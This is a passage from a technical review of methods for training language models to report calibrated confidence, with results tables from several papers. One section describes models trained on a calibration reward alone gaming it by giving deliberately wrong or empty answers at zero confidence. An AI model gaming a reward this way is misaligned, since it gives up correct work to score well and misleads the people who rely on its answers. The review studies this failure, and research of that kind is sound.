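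This is a good defense of UA-CLM as a way to detect errors. But if it is the main defense, the fair test is to recalibrate every model before comparing them. Krishnan and colleagues did not do this. They do not compare UA-CLM with temperature scaling or focal loss in their main results or appendix, and the appendix's only temperature experiment is about how to sample answers.

UA-CLM also checks correctness token by token rather than for the whole answer. If the recorded text has "film" and the model predicts "movie", the method counts an error and raises the entropy.

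### How UA-CLM performed

Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, and TriviaQA, where it answers trivia questions from memory. They trained on 20% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table shows the ECE for whole answers.

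| Training | 7B, CoQA | 7B, TriviaQA | 13B, CoQA | 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0561 | 0.2304 | 0.0559 | 0.2133 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0343 | 0.2407 | 0.0323 | 0.2241 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.0588 | 0.3111 | 0.0595 | 0.1517 |
| Calibration tuning | 0.0410 | 0.2276 | 0.0992 | 0.1937 |
| UA-CLM | 0.0094 | 0.2090 | 0.0084 | 0.1365 |

UA-CLM had the lowest ECE in every column. On CoQA, the 7-billion-parameter model was about equally accurate with cross-entropy (92.5%) and UA-CLM (92.6%), so the fall in ECE from 0.0343 to 0.0094 came from better confidence estimates. However, the model was already well calibrated with cross-entropy, so there was little calibration error to remove.

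On TriviaQA, the more demanding test, the same model's ECE fell only from 0.2407 to 0.2090, while its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.1%. If a model is overconfident throughout, a 5.8-point gain in accuracy lowers its ECE by 5.8 points even if its confidence stays the same. The ECE fell by 3.2 points, so the accuracy gain could explain the whole drop. Another table in the paper gives a smaller accuracy gain of 3.7 points, which would still be enough. The larger model's ECE fell by 8.8 points while its accuracy rose by 7.4, so higher accuracy could also explain most of that improvement.

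The results for ranking were more consistent. On CoQA, Krishnan and colleagues tested how well entropy separated the smaller model's right answers from its wrong ones. With the average entropy of the tokens, AUROC was 0.625 after cross-entropy fine-tuning and 0.696 after UA-CLM. With semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning, AUROC was 0.689 after cross-entropy and 0.774 after UA-CLM. The original model had scored 0.747 with semantic entropy, so cross-entropy fine-tuning made this ranking worse and UA-CLM improved it. On TriviaQA, AUROC with semantic entropy rose only from 0.837 to 0.842.

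Some of the benefit transferred to other tasks. When the smaller model was trained on CoQA and tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC using token entropy was 0.720 with cross-entropy and 0.827 with UA-CLM. Training on TriviaQA and testing on CoQA gave 0.595 and 0.646. On biographies, UA-CLM barely improved the AUROC for semantic entropy, from 0.528 to 0.535, but raised it from 0.512 to 0.737 for entropy across sampled texts. Krishnan and colleagues judged these biographies against text written by GPT-4, which may contain factual errors. They report no ECE for the transfer tests.

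They also tested whether a model trained on CoQA was less certain about biomedical questions. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart by token entropy rose from 0.7828 with cross-entropy to 0.9025 with UA-CLM. The gain was similar for semantic entropy, from 0.790 to 0.906, but much smaller for entropy across samples, from 0.750 to 0.776. Only the CoQA prompts included a passage, so the scores may partly reflect how well entropy detects a missing passage as well as an unfamiliar subject.

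Krishnan and colleagues tested UA-CLM combined with cross-entropy on a model that answers questions about images. AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.537 to 0.664, but accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.4%. Training the Llama models with UA-CLM took 6% to 7% longer per token than training them with cross-entropy.

### UQ4CT: tying the choice of adapters to correctness

*Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a signal from inside the model, but trains it with a proper scoring rule. Its method, UQ4CT, attaches several LoRA adapters, called experts, to each layer. A small component called a router gives each expert a weight that depends on the input. The weights add up to 1, and the layer uses only the two experts with the largest weights.

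The sum of these two weights, averaged over all layers, is F, the model's "functional-level confidence". It is high when the router concentrates on two experts and low when it spreads its weight among many. Besides the usual training loss, UQ4CT uses

(y − F)²

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, so the expected loss is lowest when F equals the true probability of a right answer, as Niu and colleagues prove. UA-CLM has no such guarantee.

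The guarantee applies to the router's weights, not to the probability of the answer, so a model could have a perfectly calibrated F and still be overconfident in its answers. F also cannot take every value from 0 to 1. With eight experts, for example, the two largest weights add up to at least 25%. Niu and colleagues argue that better routing leads to better-calibrated answers, but the evidence for this is experimental.

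They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The mixture in the third column has the same arrangement of experts but lacks the calibration term. BLoB is a Bayesian method that averages over ten sampled versions of the adapter weights. All figures are ECE in percent.

| Data | One adapter | Mixture of experts | BLoB | UQ4CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
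| ARC-Challenge | 14.1 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Climate questions | 13.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.4 |

The mixture of experts did no better overall than a single adapter, so the improvement came from the calibration term, which cut the mixture's ECE by 36% to 68%. The advantage over BLoB is less clear, because BLoB was better on ARC-Easy and the differences on OpenBookQA and the climate questions were within the variation between runs. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

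### DART: using directions for ambiguity

A model can also be wrong because a question has more than one meaning. Someone who asks "Where is the bank?" may mean a financial bank or a riverbank, and the model can't tell which just by knowing more facts. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses a model's internal response to ambiguity to guide fine-tuning.

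They collected 907 pairs, each containing an ambiguous sentence and a rewrite that makes one meaning clear. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers, for both sentences. For each of four types of ambiguity, they averaged the difference between the two sentences' activations to get a direction.

Adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering. Steering made models more likely to treat a question as ambiguous, but it improved calibration only sporadically. The added doubt can also be spurious. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, one steered model invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama as a second possible meaning and lowered its stated confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5.

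Their fine-tuning method, DART, works better. Its loss for each example is

(1 − p) × cross-entropy + p × (change outside the ambiguity directions)²

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The second part measures how far the activations have moved from those of the original model, ignoring any movement along the four directions. If p is 0.9, cross-entropy has a weight of only 0.1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.9. An example the model already gets right can then change the activations freely only along the ambiguity directions. The weighting applies to whole examples, where UA-CLM treats each token separately.

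The first part has the same form as focal loss with γ = 1, so DART could improve calibration even if the ambiguity directions did nothing. Nikas and colleagues tested this by replacing the ambiguity directions with random ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several meanings. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't use bins, and F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

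| Method | Smooth ECE | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy accounts for more than 90% of DART's improvement over the original model. DART did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA when it used random directions, so the further fall to 0.090 seems to depend on the ambiguity directions. With those directions, DART had a lower F1 than ordinary LoRA. On AUC-EURO, which combines calibration with usefulness for decisions, it scored 0.778 and LoRA scored 0.777.

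Nikas and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and found that DART was consistently better calibrated than ordinary LoRA on multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself. They did not compare them with directions for difficulty or for a lack of knowledge, which might work as well or better.

Unlike the other papers on these losses, the DART paper also combines its method with corrections after training. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all greatly reduced calibration error without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first, with LoRA or DART, often improved the results further, and the gain in AUC-EURO over the original model remained after recalibration. These results are for confidence read from the model's probabilities. When the models output their confidence as a stated number, calibration was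 far worse, and DART generally improved it less.

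## Can a model be trained to report its confidence accurately?

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities. They can ask the model for its confidence, but the number it gives is often badly calibrated. A model could in principle learn to give accurate numbers if training rewarded it for doing so. The usual training after pretraining doesn't reward this, and some of it pushes confidence towards certainty.

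### How rewards for correct answers encourage certainty

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so it trains the model to match how often each answer occurs in the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models to reason, giving a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

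Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and A is right 70% of the time. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, where it is 0.70. A model that chose A 70% of the time would average only 0.58. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest at p = 0.7. Always choosing the likelier answer maximizes accuracy, but the probability the model gives that answer then no longer shows how likely it is to be right.

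Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. For example, if six of eight answers are right, those six become more likely. Training stops adjusting these probabilities only when all eight answers earn the same reward.

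### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on questions from seven benchmarks covering reading comprehension, news topics, common sense, trivia and grade-school mathematics. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

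| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO lowered ECE by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which could explain most of the fall.

Xie and colleagues sorted each model's trivia answers from lowest to highest confidence and split them into ten equal groups. After GRPO, the fifth group had an average confidence of 1% but was right 44% of the time, while the seventh had an average confidence of 100% but was right 79% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the fifth group had 46% confidence and 44% accuracy, and the seventh had 78% confidence and 81% accuracy. The GRPO model was underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others, and its confidence was mostly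 near 0% or 100%.

Graded confidence is easier to act on. In another test, the models looked up documents only when their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5% for the model with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 25.0% to 30.6% for the original model.

The result for supervised fine-tuning depends on the training data, which covered all seven tasks and included some of the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. Cross-entropy therefore applied directly to the "Yes" and "No" that served as confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers has no such labels, and Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than their base models. Fine-tuning on a proper loss helps most when the loss applies to the probability later used as confidence.

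*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a second study from Amazon, had similar results. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples per run. The examples were either common-sense questions or messages to classify as safe or unsafe. They also tested each model on a similar dataset it had not trained on. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table gives the largest model's ECE in percent. The last column is for a modified version of GRPO, explained below.

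| Test data | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| XSTest (new) | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 6.4 |

GRPO was about 3 points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on average but much less well calibrated. However, the GRPO models used chain-of-thought before answering, while the others answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain-of-thought alone can worsen calibration, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best checkpoint from each run.

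The models in both studies were already overconfident at the start, so neither study shows reinforcement learning making a calibrated model overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, because it applied RLVR to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On six datasets the model had not trained on, its accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%), but the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A model with 54% accuracy would have the same ECE if it stated 100% confidence every time. However, the base model's stated confidence was already poor, so RLVR made an existing problem worse.

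### Why the answer token looks certain after reasoning

To find the source of the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the models before fine-tuning. In about 95% or more of them, the answer token had a probability above 99%, whether the answer was right or wrong. GRPO can only reinforce what a model already produces, and these models produced almost no less confident answers.

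They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning that led to a different answer, taken from another question in the same dataset. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases and was again almost certain of it. The token's probability seems to measure how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

The uncertainty may still lie in the choice of reasoning. If 70% of a model's attempts end in A, and each of those gives A a probability near 1, the overall probability of A is about 70%, but you can't tell this from any single attempt.

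Their modified GRPO trains the reasoning as before but applies cross-entropy to the answer token. The target gives all the probability to the model's answer if it is right, and an equal share to every option if it is wrong. They chose not to push a wrong answer's probability below that share, because the model might then argue for one option and pick another.

This target is biased towards overconfidence. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning is right 70% of the time and there are two options. The average target for the chosen option is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the loss is lowest at a confidence of 85%. With five options, it is lowest at 76%. The method should therefore reduce overconfidence but not remove it.

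It lowered ECE compared with GRPO for every model and dataset, and accuracy stayed within 3 points. Supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated on the datasets used for training. On the moderation data, correcting the confidence with isotonic regression after ordinary GRPO gave an ECE of 4.1% to 4.9%, compared with 7.1% to 8.7% for the modified training alone. Combining the modified training with isotonic regression gave 2.8% to 3.8%.

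### Scoring a stated number

Instead of adjusting the probability of the answer, one can train the model to state a number and score that number with a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the usual choice. If a model is right 70% of the time and states 0.7, its expected score is 0.21, as in the earlier comparison of losses. If it states 0.95, the expected score is

0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27

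Exaggerating its confidence raises the model's reward slightly for each right answer but lowers it much more for each wrong one. Under RLVR, the same model would earn an average reward of 0.7 whatever confidence it stated.

Training a model to state its confidence as a number is complicated because the number is sampled as text. The model picks between separate options such as "70" and "95", so the score has no gradient with respect to the sampled number. One solution is to average the score over all the numbers the model might have written. Another is to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which doesn't need that gradient.

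### ConfTuner: a Brier score over number tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, average over the possible numbers. The model answers a question and then begins to state its confidence. At that point, the method reads the probability q_i that the model gives to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, and computes

loss = Σ_i q_i (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gives "90" a probability of 60% and "50" a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.106 when the answer is right and 0.586 when it is wrong.

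The loss is a weighted average of squared errors, so its expected value is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the smallest expected error, which is the one closest to the true chance of being right. The method needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, whereas some earlier methods first sampled many answers to estimate what the confidence should be.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Two of the models reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 instead of as a percentage. The table gives the ECE on HotpotQA and the average over four datasets the models had not trained on.

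| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Ranking improved too, with average AUROC on the new datasets rising from 0.57 to 0.66 for Llama, from 0.60 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.65 for Ministral. Accuracy mostly changed little, but it fell by 3 to 6 points for all three models on StrategyQA, where the reasoning steps are implicit in the question.

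Qwen's ECE was still 0.421 on the dataset it trained on, perhaps because the short fine-tuning run stopped far from the minimum of the loss. The training data also mattered. When Llama trained on grade-school mathematics instead, its ECE on mathematics improved from 0.128 to 0.075, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 instead of 0.041.

Much of the benefit is possible without changing the whole model. Li and colleagues also trained a separate linear layer to predict confidence from Llama's final internal state, starting from the model's own output weights. Its average ECE over the five datasets was 0.131, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner and 0.277 for the original model. Platt scaling and isotonic regression corrected DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence, although Li and colleagues argue that existing recalibration methods cannot be applied directly to stated confidence.

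### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues put the same score into reinforcement learning. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q. It then receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer stated with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

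They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when information was missing. For comparison, the table includes a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets, accuracy | New datasets, ECE | New datasets, AUROC |
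|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the second model does nearly as well as RLCR. The difference in ranking is clearer on the new datasets, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high. A model can also get a good average calibration score by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, RLVR looked well calibrated only because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and every method was right about 90% of the time on that dataset.

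The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model for the same discussion lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion.

The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR. On the new datasets, its ECE was 0.29 after RLVR and 0.17 after RLCR, with no loss of accuracy.

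Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects, although its accuracy on those subjects was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty, improved calibration further, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

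### Why a calibration reward alone can lead to wrong answers

A model can always get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Giving its best answer with accurate confidence usually scores worse. If that answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7.

The reward for correctness removes this temptation. With it, the expected reward of an honest report is

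p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.7, that answer scores 0.49 and the deliberate mistake scores 0.

Damani and colleagues observed the collapse when they took a model trained with RLVR and continued training it with the Brier reward alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all zero. Applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer prevented this, and the model reached 62.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.08. ConfTuner avoids the problem similarly, because its loss scores the confidence in an answer already written and does not reward choosing a different one.

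The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy for a right-or-wrong outcome, is also strictly proper but does not combine as safely with a correctness reward of 1. The expected reward for an honest report becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would expect −0.19, so it would do better to be wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

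To test this, Damani and colleagues had a model predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing at most five draws. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it nearly always gave the invalid answer, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. The risk of collapse seems greatest when most questions are hard for the model and an obviously wrong answer is available.

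### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning about a question and after reaching an answer, and scores each number against a different target. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right six times. The target for its confidence before reasoning is 75% in all eight attempts. The target afterwards is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones. Both scores use squared error, and the model also earns a reward for each right answer.

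The choice of target matters less before reasoning than it may seem. If a share s of the attempts is right and the model states p in each one, its average squared error against the individual outcomes is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term does not depend on p, so p = s is best whether the target is the group's success rate or each attempt's outcome. Using the group's rate mainly removes noise. But when the model reports its confidence after reasoning, the choice of target changes what it learns. A target of 75% for every attempt would train it to report 75% even when it could detect a mistake in its own work.

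Scoring against the group's rate also made training harder, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If the model states nearly the same initial confidence in all of them, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the initial confidence estimates collapsed to a few values. They therefore trained the initial confidence alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

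Both models were trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test data | 7B, RLVR | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLVR | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
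| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

On mathematics, CALIBER's accuracy was 78.0% for the smaller model, 0.9 points below RLVR's, and 81.7% for the larger one, 1.6 points below. On the other datasets, its accuracy was at most 2 points below RLVR's.

For the larger model, the difference in ECE between 0.029 and 0.022 on mathematics could easily be chance, since the test had only 1,000 questions and Finlay and colleagues also used them to select checkpoints. A simplified version of a rival method, CoCA, which asks for confidence only before reasoning, had almost the same ECE (0.023), but its AUROC was only 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. On SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time, even CALIBER remained badly overconfident.

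Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated for the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) and clearly worse for the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). On the three unfamiliar datasets, the original version had a lower ECE for both models, for example 0.082 against 0.128 for the smaller model on TriviaQA. These results support matching the target to the information the model has at the time, though the models revised their confidence only modestly. On the unfamiliar datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points during reasoning when its answer was right and fell by less than 4 points when it was wrong.

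### Does an accurate stated number make the token probabilities accurate?

A model can state accurate confidence while its token probabilities remain far too high. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by always giving its most likely answer and stating 70% confidence. The answer's tokens would then have a probability near 1. In ConfTuner, the ideal model would also give the token "70" a probability of 1.

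The reverse also fails. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models could have well-calibrated answer letters and still state poor percentages.

Experiments have not settled how much a model's stated confidence differs from its token probabilities after this training. Damani and colleagues measured the answer's token probabilities for the RLVR model but not for the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. Token probabilities can therefore help rank answers even when they are far too high. On the new datasets, however, their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR's stated confidence.

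A model's stated confidence levels can also conflict. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. With RLCR, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions it often exceeded 100%, though by less than with RLVR.

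## Do consistency objectives improve calibration?

A model can state a reasonable confidence for each answer and still contradict itself. It might give 60% to one answer, 70% to a rival answer when someone asks again, or a different number after a small change in wording. Consistency objectives train a model to avoid such disagreements. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the general form:

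loss = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a question asked under two conditions, τ₁ and τ₂, such as two wordings or two random samples. The function f picks out what should match (the answer, the confidence or the model's internal activations), and d measures how far apart the two results are.

Researchers use this idea for calibration in three ways:

- They reword a question and train the model to give the same answer with the same confidence.
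- They sample several answers to one question and train the model's confidence to match how often the answers agree.
- They train the model's stated confidence to match its measured accuracy. This needs outside labels that show which answers are right, and it includes the scoring-rule rewards used in reinforcement learning.

### What agreement can and cannot fix

Suppose the model has a probability q of being right, and its confidence averages m over several wordings. The average squared distance between its confidence and q then splits into two parts:

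average of (c − q)² = (m − q)² + average of (c − m)²

Training the model to give every wording of a question the average confidence removes the error caused by variation between wordings, but leaves any error in the average itself. Suppose the probability q that the answer is correct is 0.7, and two wordings give confidences of 0.9 and 0.5. The mean squared error falls from 0.04 to zero. If q is 0.6 and the wordings give 0.95 and 0.85, the error falls only from 0.0925 to 0.09, because the model was overconfident under both. Most of the miscalibration in instruction-tuned models is general overconfidence, so making wordings agree can't be expected to remove much of it.

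The loss is also zero for a model that gives every question the same answer with 100% confidence. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) describes a practical case in which software classifies users' requests to reuse stored plans. A classifier that gives every request about email the same wrong label is perfectly consistent, and the software will always find a stored plan. Consistency and accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

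To rule out such trivial solutions, *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for consistency objectives, combines a consistency objective with an ordinary loss based on correct answers or rewards. A weight λ sets the balance between the two, as in losses that add a calibration term to cross-entropy.

### Training guard models on paraphrases

A guard model checks another model's responses for harmful content. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found in *Guarding the Meaning* that such models are sensitive to wording. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%.

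Researchers generated paraphrases of many responses and trained six guard models to give all versions of a response the same score. The loss was the average absolute distance between each version's score and a shared target, which was either the mean score, the median score or a "skew-aware" target. The skew-aware target is the 25th percentile of the versions' scores when a few versions score much higher than the rest, the 75th when a few score much lower, and the 40th otherwise.

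The paper's abstract reports that this training improved calibration by up to 40%, although that was not its aim. The largest reduction in calibration error in the paper's tables is about 35%. The table below shows ECE in percent on a separate set of responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. Paraphrase training in the table uses the skew-aware target.

| Guard model | Before | Paraphrase training | Temperature scaling | Both |
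|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 28.68 | 18.57 | 18.09 | 11.98 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 25.55 | 18.15 | 17.42 | 11.82 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.70 | 9.02 | 5.59 | 7.32 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.67 | 12.99 | 8.66 | 4.51 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.43 | 42.82 | 32.15 | 21.95 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.35 | 44.41 | 38.46 | 23.67 |

Paraphrase training lowered ECE for four models and raised it for the two Granite models, which were already fairly well calibrated. Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than paraphrase training alone for all six. Combining them gave the lowest ECE for five models, but this comparison is unfair to temperature scaling alone, because the temperature search stopped at 5 and four of the original models reached that limit. The ShieldGemma models were right only about 48% of the time on a two-way choice, so a higher temperature could have reduced their ECE much further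 by moving their confidence closer to 50%.

Pinneri and Louizos suggest that consistency itself makes probabilities more reliable, but their results with the mean and median targets count against this explanation. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.273 before training, 0.273 with the mean target, 0.287 with the median target and 0.242 with the skew-aware target. Training with any of the three targets encourages agreement, and the median target reduced changes of verdict about as much as the skew-aware target did, or more. The improvement in calibration therefore seems to depend on where the target falls among the scores. The skew-aware target is often below the middle of the scores, so it probably corrected models that were too sure that responses were safe.

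The quality of the paraphrases also matters, because sentences with different meanings should sometimes get different scores. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. On a standard test, 64% of the sentence pairs it labeled equivalent really were, or 83% if they kept only its most confident predictions. Some of the training pairs may therefore have differed in meaning.

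The gain in consistency carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The models changed their verdicts less often on responses they had rated clearly unsafe, but three of the six changed their verdicts more often on responses they had rated clearly safe.

### Turning repeated samples into confidence targets

Agreement among sampled answers gives a target for confidence without changing the wording. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built their training data in four steps:

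1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Take the most common answer and record its share of the ten.
3. Look up how often the most common answer is right at that level of agreement, across the whole dataset.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that answer and state that accuracy as its confidence, plus or minus up to 5 percentage points of random noise.

For instance, answers that appeared in eight of ten samples on difficult multiple-choice questions might be right only 35% of the time. The model would then learn to output a confidence near 35% rather than 80%. After training, it can do this with only one response per question.

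To test the third step, they also trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini that stated the raw agreement. MMLU-Pro contains college-level questions, most with ten options, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Measure and data | Before | Raw agreement | Agreement mapped to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| ECE, GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| ECE, TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
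| AUROC, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| AUROC, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Raw agreement was enough to teach the model to rank its answers, and the mapping hardly changed AUROC. But without the mapping, which requires correct answers as labels, the model stayed badly overconfident.

The errors before training are unusually large, partly because Steyvers and colleagues left out many questions on which all ten samples agreed. This made the spread of agreement levels more even but left a harder set of questions. Training did not significantly change accuracy, as expected, because the model learned to repeat its most common answer whether or not it was right.

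The random noise didn't affect calibration or ranking, but it made the model's stated confidence more varied. On TriviaQA, the model used 81 different confidence values when trained with noise and 12 without it.

### What transferred to other questions and tasks

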